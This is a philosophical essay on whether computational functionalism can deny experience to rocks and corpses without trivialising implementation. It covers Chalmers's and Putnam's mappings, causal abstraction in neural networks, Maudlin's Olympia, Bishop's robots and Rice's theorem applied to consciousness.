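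Dehghani (2026), in *Autonomous Physical Computation*, offers a physical test that might avoid this circle. Suppose that *F* takes each physical state to the next one, *G* does the same for the abstract states, and Π is the mapping from physical to abstract states. Then the system implements *G* only if

Π(*F*(*x*)) = *G*(Π(*x*))

for the physical states *x* in question. In other words, mapping a state and then applying the abstract rule gives the same result as letting the system change and then mapping it. Putnam's rock satisfies this equation for the states it actually goes through. But Dehghani also requires the abstract states to correspond to separate physical basins whose transitions are stable under noise. A basin is a range of conditions to which a system returns after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

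A tiny change in temperature could take the rock out of Putnam's *a*, so *a* is not a basin. The rock has some basins, because it can lie on one side or another, but they give it only a few simple states. The corpse has lost its most important basins. A living neuron returns to its resting voltage after a small disturbance and fires after a larger one, while a neuron that has lost its ion gradients does neither.

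Dehghani thinks that a system is an autonomous computer only if some internal state selects its next operation, so stable records are not enough. His example is a droplet that bounces on a vibrating bath of liquid. Each bounce makes waves that fade slowly, so the bath keeps a record of where the droplet has been, and the slope of the waves steers the droplet's next move. Experimenters have made a droplet retrace its path and erase the record as it went. Dehghani accepts that this system writes, stores, reads and erases information, but he doesn't count it as an autonomous computer, because the experimenters have to trigger the erasing.

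Anyone applying the test has to decide how much noise a basin must withstand, and for how long. A scratch on the rock may last for centuries, while many memory chips lose their contents within seconds unless a circuit keeps refreshing them. The clock and dial are also a problem for the test, because a good wristwatch's readings are very stable. Chalmers's mapping groups many of these readings under one letter. We could exclude it by allowing only one basin for each abstract state, but then the laptop couldn't store the same digit in a chip and on a disk.

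### Mechanisms that have the function of computing

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism with the function of manipulating certain states according to a rule. The rule has to be medium-independent, meaning it depends only on differences between the states and not on what they are made of. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, use Piccinini's treatment of digits to explain how this limits the ways we can map physical states to computational ones. We could swap the labels "0" and "1" without changing anything in a chip, but we can't group its voltages as we please, because the chip responds to some of them in one way and to others in another.

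The rock has no parts whose function is to process digits or anything like them, so it doesn't compute. The corpse is a harder case because the dead woman's brain may still be an organ for processing signals, just as a broken calculator is still a device for calculating. But the brain isn't processing any signals, so a functionalist can exclude it by requiring the system to be carrying out its function now.

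The main open question is what gives a part its function. A calculator's parts get their functions from its designers, but nobody designed the brain. If functions come from evolutionary history, an exact copy of the woman that formed by chance would compute nothing, and a functionalist might have to deny that it felt anything. This would conflict with step 4 of the argument from rocks and corpses, which required experience to depend on physical facts about the object itself at the time. If functions come from what a part now contributes to survival, two theorists may disagree about which contributions count. Dehghani separately objects that the mechanistic account lacks a concrete tie to physical dynamics and so remains descriptive.

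### Simple mappings

A more mathematical restriction requires the mapping to be simple. Aaronson, in a 2011 essay on why philosophers should care about computational complexity, considers the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To get moves from the waterfall, someone would have to translate a chess position into a state of the water, let the water fall, and translate the result back into a move. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that uses a waterfall this way, there is an equally good program that doesn't use it and needs about the same time and memory. If he is right, the translation does all the computation needed to choose the moves. Translating a chess computer's output into a move is trivial, so without the computer we would still have to compute the move.

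The same test excludes Putnam's rock, whose mapping contains the whole run of the automaton. Suppose the automaton has 20 parts with two values each and runs for a million steps. Each entry in the mapping picks out one of 2²⁰ states, which takes 20 bits, so the whole list takes 20 million bits. To extend the list to step 1,000,001, we would have to run the automaton again ourselves. If the same automaton described 20 living neurons, the mapping could be "firing is 1, silent is 0" however long they were active. There seems to be no such short rule for the woman's body an hour after her death.

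Simplicity can be measured in several ways, though, such as by the length of the mapping's shortest description or the time it takes to apply, and these can give different results. Complexity theorists usually study how that time grows as problems get larger, for example when chess is played on bigger boards. But a particular woman's brain has only one size, and a large enough lookup table can always replace the calculation for a problem of fixed size. The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary. "Firing" is a short word in neuroscience but would take very long to describe in terms of atoms, and Putnam's mapping would be short in a language that had a word for *a*. Choosing the vocabulary therefore brings back the question of which states are natural.

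Even if we agreed on how to measure the share of a computation that the mapping does, we would need a cut-off for how large that share can be. The mapping does almost none of the computation for the neurons and almost all of it for the rock, so nearly any cut-off in between gives the expected verdicts. These cases don't help with a system whose mapping does a third of the computation.

A computer using homomorphic encryption is a real example of a system that is hard to classify. It calculates with encrypted data without decrypting them. Anyone with the secret key can decrypt the result and get the same answer an ordinary calculation would give. Suppose, as many functionalists believe, that a detailed simulation of the woman's brain would have her experiences. Aaronson asks what happens if the simulation runs entirely under this kind of encryption and the only key is far away.

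Anyone with the key can use a short, quick procedure to map the computer's memory to all the simulated neurons. Without the key, the memory looks like random noise, and if the encryption is secure, nobody could find that mapping within any realistic time. If the rule requires only that a simple mapping exist, the encrypted simulation has the woman's experiences. If the rule also requires that someone be able to find the mapping by studying the machine, the encrypted simulation has no experience, even though the unencrypted version does.

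Both answers have problems. Destroying a key on another planet surely can't end a headache inside the computer, because it changes nothing in the computer. But if a mapping may include a secret key, we have to decide how long the key may be, because a key as long as the data could turn random noise into almost anything.

The other rules also give different results for the encrypted simulation. If each simulated neuron has its own encrypted number in its own part of the memory, and the numbers depend on each other as the simulation requires, that counts in its favour under Chalmers's rule about separate parts. But an encrypted "firing" can take an enormous number of forms with nothing obvious in common, which counts against it under the rule about natural states. Both rules exclude the rock and the corpse, so we can't use those cases to choose between them.

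### Neural networks and causal abstraction

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same problem in practice. They can record and change any value inside a network, and they want to know which algorithm it carries out. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build on Chalmers's account to define when a network implements an algorithm. They illustrate their definition with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both.

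The obvious algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, compares those in the second, and checks whether the two results agree. A network implements this algorithm if changes inside the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes in the algorithm. For example, if a researcher sets the network's state to correspond to "the second pair matches" when that pair doesn't match, the network's answer should reverse.

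Geiger and his co-workers trained a network on this task but could not find separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons, because networks usually spread information over many overlapping neurons. They found the algorithm after mathematically rotating the network's values, which produced new variables that each combined several neurons. A strict rule requiring separate parts would have excluded this algorithm. Geiger and his co-workers therefore let researchers translate a system into new variables first, and they define implementation relative to a class of permitted translations.

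Geiger and colleagues also give an example of a strange translation. One part of a simple circuit records whether the first pair matches, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part records whether the second pair matches. But we can define a new variable that is 1 when the values of those two parts agree and 0 when they differ, which makes it 1 exactly when the second pair matches. Under this translation, the circuit counts as comparing the pairs separately, and they ask whether we would want to say that it does.

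Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much depends on the class of translations. If a translation may be any reversible function of the values in each layer, then every network implements every algorithm for the task it performs, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer of the network keeps all the information about the input, so different inputs never produce the same activity.
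- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof also considers only changes that put a part of the network into a state that some input could have produced.

Roughly, the theorem holds because each layer's activity identifies the input exactly. A complicated enough translation can include all the algorithm's calculations and assign their results to that activity. When a researcher changes one of these results, the translation can supply a pattern of activity that makes the network produce the output the algorithm requires. Chalmers's strip of paper worked similarly, because it kept a different record for every series of inputs. The theorem also resembles Putnam's more limited claim about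 automata with inputs and outputs.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find such translations. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to do this. Yet with flexible translations, the researchers matched an algorithm for the task to models of all sizes, and the match was perfect even for models whose parameters were still random. In a version of the task with two pairs of objects, a small random network matched the algorithm in over 80% of tests.

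The results for the random networks go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that perform the task. These networks are the closest thing in the experiments to a rock, since nobody had arranged their connections to do anything in particular. The translation seems much more likely to have solved the task than the random network does. This fits Aaronson's point about the waterfall and shows that testing how a system responds to changes doesn't prevent triviality if the mapping is unrestricted.

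A better test might require a mapping to work in new cases or to be linear, like a rotation. A mapping found using sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. Mappings that only rotate the values also followed the language model's actual ability more closely as training went on, although they sometimes scored higher than the model. Sutter and colleagues find the case for linear mappings intuitive but say they can't justify it formally. Requiring linearity might also exclude algorithms that are really there, because some networks trained for simpler tasks store information non-linearly.

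The theorem doesn't apply to the rock or the corpse, since neither takes in sentences and gives the right answers. It is still indirectly relevant to them, because a functionalist who says that the woman implements her algorithm and that the rock and the corpse don't has to say which mappings count as implementing it.

### The claim that computation needs a conscious mapmaker

One response to this freedom is that there are no facts about computation unless someone chooses a mapping. Lerchner (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that computation is a description only an experiencing agent can supply, so it can't be what produces experience. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker.

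Lerchner argues that the abstract states in a mapping are concepts, and that concepts exist only in creatures that formed them from experience. A person forms the concept of red, for example, by seeing many red things and picking out what those experiences share. Since the abstract states exist in somebody's mind, he concludes that the mapping can't belong to the machine alone.

He accepts that a transistor can settle at a stable voltage without an observer. But he thinks the voltage becomes the symbol "1" only when a mapmaker assigns it a symbol from a fixed set. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker has decided to treat both voltages as the same symbol. He infers that the computation follows the mapmaker's rules and not the machine's physics.

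On this view, a laptop doesn't compute anything by itself any more than a rock or a corpse does. The woman differs from all three in what she physically is, not in any program she runs. Lerchner says his argument doesn't require experience to be biological, though he thinks a conscious organism depends on its metabolism. The claim about mapmakers rules out running a program as the criterion, but it doesn't identify the physical feature that the woman has and her corpse lacks.

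Lerchner's argument is convincing about meanings, since nothing in a series of voltages determines whether it stands for a tune or for share prices. But a functionalist can say that experience depends on how the states affect one another, not on what they stand for, and a gate's response to 2.0 and 2.1 volts doesn't depend on whether anyone decides to treat them alike. Lerchner also points out that a logic gate switches because of its voltage and not because anything hurts. We could say the same of a neuron, which fires because enough ions have crossed its membrane, so this can't be what prevents the machine from feeling pain.

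Lerchner compares a simulated brain to a computer simulation of photosynthesis, which produces no sugar. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) answers a similar argument by Searle by pointing out that a simulated calculator is a real calculator. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like sugar or more like calculation, so neither comparison can settle the dispute.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Lerchner against people who adopt something like Piccinini's account. It argues that even if mechanisms restrict which mappings count, saying that a brain and a chip carry out the same computation still means ignoring some of the differences between them, and a mapmaker has to decide which physical systems belong together. Anyone who states the similarity does have to do this, but it doesn't follow that the similarity depends on that person. Saturn had rings before anyone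 decided to classify planets by whether they have rings.

### Organisation that doesn't depend on labels

Ma and Kanai try to identify which facts about a computation would remain if there were no observers. They propose two criteria for any computational property that experience might depend on.

First, the property must stay the same when we relabel the system's variables without changing how they behave. A triangle's angles meet this condition because renaming the graph's axes doesn't change them, but which side of a coin counts as heads is only a matter of labelling. Second, the property must depend on how the variables constrain one another, which shows in how the system responds when something changes one of them. A lookup table and a recording fail the second condition even if they produce the right outputs, because changing their internal states doesn't have the effects it would have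 in the original system.

Ma and Kanai illustrate the difference with two simple devices. A strip made of two metals bends predictably when it warms. It passes the relabelling test, but at this level of description it has only one variable, so there is no other variable for it to constrain. A Hopfield network is a set of simple units that settles into one of several stored patterns and returns to it after a small disturbance. It meets both criteria, though Ma and Kanai don't think it is a plausible candidate for experience. The criteria are only necessary conditions, and a theory of consciousness has to add others.

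To answer Lerchner, Ma and Kanai separate three kinds of work that go into identifying a computation. *Label selection* is deciding what to call the states, such as reading a voltage as a note or a price. They agree that this depends entirely on the observer. *Partition selection* is choosing the boundary of the system, the variables that describe it, and the changes we may make to it. They say this involves theory but, unlike a label, can be wrong, because the chosen variables may fail to respond as predicted. *Grain selection* is finding the level of detail that matters. They think we can settle this from the system's own behaviour once the partition is fixed, for example by choosing the level at which changing the present state tells us most about the next one.

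Lerchner's argument works against views on which experience depends on labels. To defeat other views, he would have to show that choosing variables is just another way of assigning labels. Ma and Kanai argue that he hasn't shown this, and they seem to be right, but their own answer has two weak points.

Experiments don't identify a single partition. If we describe the rock only by its temperature, it resembles the metal strip and fails the second criterion. If we describe it atom by atom, it might pass, because each atom pushes and pulls on its neighbours, and disturbing one affects the others in a lawful way. The corpse might pass too, since Ma and Kanai think that many biological control systems meet the criterion, and some of its cells are still regulating themselves an hour after death. Both partitions of the rock make correct predictions, so neither is wrong in Ma and Kanai's sense.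 The criteria alone therefore don't exclude either object, and the further conditions are needed to exclude them.

The other weak point is what counts as a successful prediction. Sutter and colleagues correctly predicted how random networks would respond to changes, using variables created by a flexible translation. If such variables are allowed, passing this kind of test doesn't show that the organisation belongs to the system. Ma and Kanai need to limit how variables may combine the physical states, and to defend that limit without relying on anyone's preferences.

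Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that a system may implement a computation under a mapping contrived by an observer without realising it intrinsically. For intrinsic realisation, they require that the differences between the groups of physical states in the mapping affect how the system behaves.

In earlier work they had identified such groups mathematically. Two states *x* and *y* belonged together if the system would give the same output from both after every possible series of inputs *w*:

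*x* ~ *y* if and only if *b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every *w*,

where *b* is the output that follows. This leaves nothing to the observer once the inputs and outputs are fixed. If the rock has no outputs that depend on its inputs or its state, all its states fall into one group, and the corpse's do too if we treat it the same way. But the same thing happens to the completely paralysed woman if outputs have to reach the surface of her body. The method also can't distinguish a lookup table from a brain with the same behaviour, as Kanai and Ma acknowledge.

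Changes and measurements inside the system now count too. This separates the woman from the lookup table, and it could separate the paralysed patient from the corpse, whose neurons no longer respond to one another. But a theory then has to specify which internal changes and measurements are allowed, and someone who allowed enough of them could again find a great deal of structure in the rock. Ma and Kanai accept that some choice remains even at the last stage. Different methods of selecting the grain may pick out different levels in the same system, and which method we use depends on what we take consciousness to be.

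### How much triviality survives

Sprevak's 2018 survey of triviality arguments distinguishes the complaint that an account of implementation ascribes computations to too many objects from the complaint that it ascribes too many computations to the objects that do compute. The restrictions answer the first complaint much better than the second. Putnam's result depends on a kind of mapping that almost nobody now accepts. A rock may still implement some simple automata, but no one has shown that, under any of the stricter rules, it implements one as complex as a waking brain's. A functionalist can therefore deny experience to the rock and the corpse without contradiction, provided that simple automata aren't enough for experience.

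The second complaint is harder to answer. The woman's brain implements many automata at different levels of detail, and the theorem about neural networks suggests it would implement many more if we allowed flexible mappings. This would be a problem even if everyone agreed that she was conscious. If one of those automata is sufficient for a headache and another for feeling well, a functionalist has to explain why she doesn't have both experiences at once.

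Sprevak also distinguishes the use of computation in science from its use in a theory of what minds are. Geiger and colleagues say that our choice of permitted translations should depend on what we want from a computational explanation. That works in science, where one researcher may reasonably prefer the translations that best predict how a network will behave in new cases, another with a different purpose can choose differently, and both may learn something. But whether the woman has a headache doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, so a functionalist about experience can't let the choice vary with the researcher's aims.

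## Whether what a system would have done can affect its experience

Chalmers excluded the rock by requiring a system to follow an automaton's rules even in states and under inputs that never occur. A functionalist who adopts this condition must say that the woman's headache depends partly on what her brain would have done if something else had happened to it. Yet a headache seems to depend only on what is happening in her head while it hurts. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, support this impression with an example from the philosopher Colin Klein. An anaesthetic presumably removes experience by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. The example doesn't test this interpretation, because the drug reaches both kinds of neuron at once.

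### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, turned this conflict into an argument against computational functionalism. He uses Turing machines, which read and change symbols on a tape, one location at a time, according to a table of rules. He argues that these three claims can't all be true:

- **Sufficiency.** For any experience, such as a toothache, there is a program and a tape such that every machine running that program on that tape has the experience.
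- **Necessity.** Only a system that is carrying out some nontrivial computation can have the experience.
- **Supervenience.** What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

The sufficiency condition is computational functionalism, and the necessity condition is close to what a functionalist must add to rule out experience in the rock. Maudlin supports supervenience by noting that stimulating part of a brain produces a pain or a visual experience at that moment. He uses supervenience only to infer that an inert object can't give a system experience, or take it away, if the two don't interact.

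He then asks how little physical activity a machine needs to run the toothache program. He rules out tricks like Putnam's, such as counting a rock on a table as changing state only because a minute has passed. He also doesn't rely on the idea that odd materials can't feel anything.

Maudlin starts with Klara, an ordinary machine that runs the program. Klara could be made of anything, but he imagines clockwork, perhaps as big as the solar system. The tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one binary digit by being full or empty. Maudlin rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them on one particular run. If Klara visits a trough twice, he adds a second trough at the later position and connects the two with a pipe so they always match. On this run, Klara now only moves right, one trough at a time.

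A much simpler device can now make the same changes. An arm with a hose travels along the row, filling the troughs Klara would have filled and striking a rod to open the drain of each trough Klara would have emptied. A barrier diverts the water from troughs that should stay as they are. But the arm would move the same way whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't running the program. At most it computes a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input. The necessity claim therefore implies that the arm has no toothache.

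Maudlin then adds the missing responses. He puts a complete copy of Klara beside each trough, and a wooden block in the copy's gears holds it at the corresponding step of the run. A float in the trough sits at the level the water should be at when the arm arrives, and a chain connects the float to the block. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and another chain stops the arm. Maudlin calls the device Olympia.

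Olympia responds correctly to every possible tape, so it follows the program's whole table of rules. The sufficiency claim therefore implies that it has a toothache when it runs on the original tape. During that run the arm passes from left to right, but no float moves and every copy of Klara stands still. If we disconnect the copies and repeat the run, the arm does the same thing, but the device is no longer running the program and so has no toothache. The physical activity was the same in both runs, so supervenience rules out any difference in experience.

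Two smaller changes make the problem clearer. In one, Maudlin hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara, where it touches nothing. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would now jam, so Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other tapes. In the other, the chains slowly rust over many runs until they would snap if pulled. A functionalist has to say that Olympia's toothache disappears in both cases, though nothing in the machine moves differently.

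Maudlin argues that a difference in what would have happened need not be a difference in physical activity. He gives the example of a pinball machine whose ball always follows the same path. Removing a few pins that the ball never comes near would change how it would behave after a different launch, but not its actual path or the physical explanation of that path.

A functionalist could avoid the contradiction by giving up necessity and accepting that the arm alone has a toothache. But then it is hard to say why the rock can't have one too, since the arm would make the same movements whatever the tape contained. In *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein stresses that Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on Putnam's result. Maudlin assumes that conditions on what a system would do prevent objects from implementing everything, so his argument applies to functionalists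 who have used those conditions to exclude the rock.

Maudlin allows that brains made of silicon or water pipes might be conscious, and that the right computational structure might be necessary for experience. He denies only that running a program is sufficient, because Olympia's idle machinery would produce the right responses to other inputs but contributes nothing to the actual activity.

### Bishop's robots

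A functionalist might not trust our judgements about a machine as strange as Olympia. Bishop (2002) argues against Chalmers in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reaching a similar result by removing parts instead of adding them.

Bishop begins with an example from Alan Turing, a wheel with three positions that clicks round one position each second unless someone applies a brake. A lamp lights at one of the positions. The wheel has six rules, one for each combination of position and brake setting. But if we know the brake will stay off, we need only three of them to predict what the wheel does.

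Bishop then imagines a robot, R1, whose program copies the organisation of a conscious system in fine detail. Its camera always faces a red square, and the robot reports that it sees red. A second robot, R2, gets the same series of computational states from an ordinary object by using Putnam's mapping. On the view he opposes, only R1 has experience, because only R1 would have responded properly to other inputs.

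Since the input never changes, R1 never runs most of its program. Bishop deletes the branches R1 won't take, one at a time, until a single sequence of steps is left. The robot's activity and reports stay the same throughout. If R1 had a vivid experience of red and the last robot in the series had none, the experience must have changed somewhere along the way, as in Chalmers's fading-qualia argument. Yet any two neighbouring robots differ only in code that neither runs. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting such code could affect experience. He infers that R1 and R2 experience the same thing, and so if R1 has experience, every open physical system does too.

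Chalmers objects that every system in his own series stays sensitive to its inputs, while R2 ignores them, like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers with another version of R1, whose damaged camera link leaves an image of a red square permanently in its memory. This robot would report red whatever was in front of it. But its program and the data it reads are the same as before, so Bishop thinks its experience must be the same too, like a person's hallucination of red.

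This answer is weaker than the original argument. The damaged robot can't respond to the world, but its program would still respond differently to a different image in its memory. Likewise, the completely paralysed patient's neurons would still respond to changes in one another's activity. Deleting branches removes these internal responses too, so a functionalist can hold that the deletions affect experience even if the damage doesn't.

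The robot with a single line of steps also differs from the rock. In the robot, each step still causes the next through the same circuits as before, whereas in R2, Putnam's mapping groups unrelated conditions to produce the right labels. Even if deleting unused code never affects experience, Bishop has shown only that R1 and its stripped-down version are alike in experience. To extend this to the rock, he must also assume that only the order of the computational states matters, and a functionalist has good reason to reject that assumption.

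### A brain that repeats a recording

We can test this assumption by keeping the order of events in a brain but removing the connections between them. Suppose researchers record every neuron in the woman's brain during one minute of a headache. Later they cut the connections between her neurons and stimulate each one at exactly the recorded times, so that the whole pattern of firing repeats.

Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which a brain's neurons are separated and eventually scattered across the universe, while devices called "impulse cartridges" make each neuron fire when it would have fired in the intact brain. Zuboff uses the story to question whether the state of a person's nervous system determines her experience. Maudlin replies that a functionalist can easily answer this. In the original brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A hadn't, but with the cartridges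 B fires whatever A does. The scattered neurons are therefore not running the same program as the brain, so a functionalist can deny that they have a headache even if the brain had one.

Maudlin finds it much harder to accept what functionalism implies about a smaller change. Suppose researchers record a brain twice, and every neuron fires in exactly the same pattern both times. Between the recordings, someone cuts a connection that played no part in either. Cutting it changes the program, so a functionalist has to allow that the person might have been conscious only the first time.

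In the replayed brain, the neurons no longer cause each other to fire, whereas cutting the unused connection leaves all the actual causes in place. Someone who thinks the replayed brain feels nothing can therefore attribute this to the missing causes, without supposing that what the brain would have done in other circumstances matters.

A variation on Zuboff's cartridges changes what the woman's brain would have done without changing what causes its activity. Suppose that each cartridge is ready but fires only if a neuron's usual signal fails to arrive. For a minute, every signal arrives, so no cartridge fires. Her brain works normally, but it is no longer true that B would have stayed silent if A had. If we count the cartridges as part of the system, the system no longer follows her automaton's rules, and her headache should be in doubt. If we count them as outside influences, her brain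 still follows the rules. But it is hard to believe that her headache depends on whether we count unused cartridges as part of the system.

### Between the rock and the idle machinery

Gary Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, combines these arguments with Putnam's and argues that functionalists face a dilemma. If a system can compute without being sensitive to its inputs, rocks and pails of water carry out computations, perhaps including those sufficient for a mind. If computing requires this sensitivity, functionalists must give up the idea that experience depends only on physical activity. To avoid both results, they need a condition that demands more than the right series of states but doesn't depend on idle machinery.

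Some people would rather accept that idle parts matter. A silent neuron is still physically present, so removing it does change the brain. Campero and colleagues mention that inactive elements count in integrated information theory, and suggest that an artificial neuron carries information even when it isn't firing. On this view, Chalmers's condition needs no change and still excludes the rock.

This response is consistent, but its supporters still have to explain why some idle parts matter and others don't. A silent artificial neuron can affect the next layer, which uses the neuron's value of zero in a calculation. The pieces of metal in Olympia affect nothing during the run. Maudlin argues that even if experience depends on more than activity, it remains inexplicable that metal touching nothing could end a toothache.

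In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle distinguishes having a particular conscious state from running a program for consciousness. She compares Olympia with a machine that can multiply any two numbers but only receives problems in which one number is zero. It always outputs zero, and the parts it would use for other problems stay idle. We need to know about those parts to say that it is running a multiplication program, but nobody concludes from this that a computational theory of multiplication is impossible. Similarly, she thinks having a toothache depends on present activity, while running a program for consciousness also depends on what would happen with other inputs.

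This preserves supervenience, but only by giving up the necessity claim. Hardcastle accepts that the arm alone has the experience, though she wouldn't call it a conscious system. She also concludes that if the wind briefly blew leaves into an arrangement matching her brain state on waking, the leaves would have that waking experience for a moment. If such a match is enough, the rock might have experiences whenever its changing states match a brain's. Hardcastle's distinction doesn't restrict what counts as a match, so her reply doesn't rule out experience in the rock.

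In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) tries to keep both supervenience and the exclusion of ordinary objects. A disposition is a tendency something has because of its present makeup, as salt tends to dissolve because of how its ions hold together. In Klein's theory, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. A system can therefore run a program on some of its possible inputs without having the structure to run it on the others. Bishop's robot could still be running its program on the red square after he deletes the unused branches, and cutting an unused connection in the woman's brain would not affect her experience.

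Putnam's original rock seems to fail this test, because it has no stable tendency to go from his state *a* to his state *b*. But Chalmers thinks most rocks contain a reliable clock, and a reliable clock does tend to advance. If a system needs the right dispositions for only one series of inputs, a clock and a suitable mapping might be enough. To exclude the clock, Klein must also require a system's dispositions to correspond to the program's individual operations. Bartlett argues that Klein's attempt to save computational theories of experience fails.

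Klein later offered a different answer to Maudlin. In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, he classifies Olympia with the machines that Turing called O-machines, which can get some results in a single step from an added "oracle". Olympia still computes, but it only reproduces a fixed series of changes, which is a different kind of computing from Klara's. A functionalist could then say that only Klara's kind produces a toothache. However, Klein distinguishes the two kinds by the basic operations on which someone could intervene. This again relies on facts about something that doesn't happen, so it isn't clear that his answer avoids the original problem.

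Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia doesn't compute at all, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of the activity. When Klara reads a trough, the water level helps determine what the gears do next. In Olympia, the water only leaves the float where it already was, and the arm continues under its own power. If Barnes is right, Olympia has no toothache, whether or not rusted chains or pieces of metal keep its idle machinery from working, and the sufficiency claim can still be true of Klara.

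This fits Maudlin's view that experience depends on causal structure, though Barnes makes having the right causes part of computing itself. It also fits the neuron cases. The replayed brain fails the test because its neurons don't cause each other to fire, while the brain with cartridges on standby passes. If we extend the requirement from inputs to internal parts, the rock would fail too, because neither half of it caused the other's changes in the two-part automaton example.

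It is harder to say what makes a cause active. A neuron can affect its neighbour by staying silent, for example when firing would have inhibited the neighbour. If silence doesn't count as an active cause, Barnes's condition leaves out part of how a brain works. If it does, someone could say that the float in Olympia affects the arm by not moving, since its movement would have stopped the arm. Barnes needs a criterion that counts the neuron's silence as an active cause without also counting the float's stillness.

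Relying on actual causes also removes one of the main obstacles to finding a brain's activity in a rock, because the rock would have to match only what the brain actually did. Even if each of the woman's roughly 85 billion neurons fired a thousand times a second, her brain would produce fewer than 10¹⁴ firings per second. A rock of her weight contains more than 10²⁷ atoms, all affecting their neighbours.

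These numbers don't show that the rock contains a match. Each firing depends on signals from particular neurons, while an atom in a rock responds to everything around it, so most of its interactions would have to be left out of the comparison. Barnes's approach doesn't need the unused possibilities that caused trouble for Chalmers, but it excludes the rock only if mappings are restricted, with limits on which physical events may stand for a firing and which influences we may ignore. Without those limits, someone could choose a different set of atoms for every firing and disregard everything else that affected them.

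## Whether a nontrivial property of programs could be detected

Even if functionalists agreed on which mappings count, and so knew which programs a given object was running, they would still need to know which programs produce experience. Computability theory studies which problems programs can solve. If experience is nontrivial, meaning that some programs have it and others lack it, a result in this field seems to rule out a procedure that can tell for every program whether it produces experience, even given a good theory of experience.

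### Rice's theorem

In computability theory, a program takes a whole number as input and either stops with an output or runs forever. The function it computes pairs each input with its output, or with no output if the program runs forever on that input. Infinitely many programs compute each such function, because anyone can lengthen a program with steps that don't change the result.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". For programs, this means that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has the property. Computer scientists call such a property undecidable.

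The proof relies on Turing's result about the halting problem, that no algorithm can determine, for every program *a* and input *i*, whether *a* eventually stops when given *i*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) introduces Rice's theorem with the function that adds 1 to any number. Suppose we had a perfect detector for programs that compute this function. To find out whether *a* stops on *i*, we would write a new program *t* that takes a number *n* and does two things:

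1. Run *a* on *i* and ignore the result.
2. Output *n* + 1.

If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* computes *n* + 1. If *a* runs forever, *t* never reaches its second step, so it outputs nothing. We give the text of *t* to the detector without running *t*, and the detector returns yes if *a* stops on *i* and no if it doesn't. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

The same proof works for any other nontrivial *P* if we replace the second step with a program whose function has *P*. This assumes that a program that never outputs anything lacks *P*. If it has *P*, we can use the property of lacking *P* instead, because reversing the answers of a detector for one property gives a detector for the other.

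### LaForge's trilemma

Stuart LaForge applied the theorem to experience in a post to the mailing list extropy-chat. LaForge (2017), in *Trilemma of Consciousness*, argued that one of these claims must be true:

- Every program has experience.
- Some programs have experience, but no algorithm can decide which.
- Experience is not a property of programs at all.

LaForge called this informal argument of a few lines a sketch. He had earlier hoped to derive a similar result from Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, but found that modern set theory has axioms designed to block the paradox.

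Adrian Tymes, another member of the list, replied with a counterexample. If we number all the programs, having a number greater than 1 is a nontrivial property, because the first program lacks it and the rest have it. Yet anyone can check a program's number. LaForge answered that the theorem covers only "semantic" properties, which concern what a program does, and that a program's number is not one of them.

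He was right about the theorem, but his answer shows that the trilemma leaves out a premise. Rice's theorem applies to experience only if any two programs that compute the same function are alike in experience. Formal Philosophy's online tutorial *Consciousness, computationalism, and Rice's theorem* (2026) lists this as a separate premise, alongside the claims that experience is a property of computation and that it is nontrivial.

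The extra premise is close to behaviourism, and a functionalist has good reason to reject it. Two machines can both output only zeros even though only one of them tests whether numbers are prime, and a lookup table might feel nothing even if its answers matched a person's. So LaForge left out the possibility that some programs have experience because of how they work inside, and that an algorithm could identify them.

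*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) distinguishes properties of functions from what it calls traits of machines. For example, having exactly twelve internal states is a trait of some Turing machines but not others, and an algorithm can check for it by counting the states. If experience required only that a program's text contain a certain arrangement of parts, an algorithm could check for that too.

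Behaviour in this sense also doesn't determine a program's speed, since a programmer can slow a program down without changing its outputs. Fox suspects that intelligence depends partly on speed, because people would be less inclined to call a chatbot intelligent if it took a year to answer. If experience also required a minimum speed, Rice's theorem would not apply to it.

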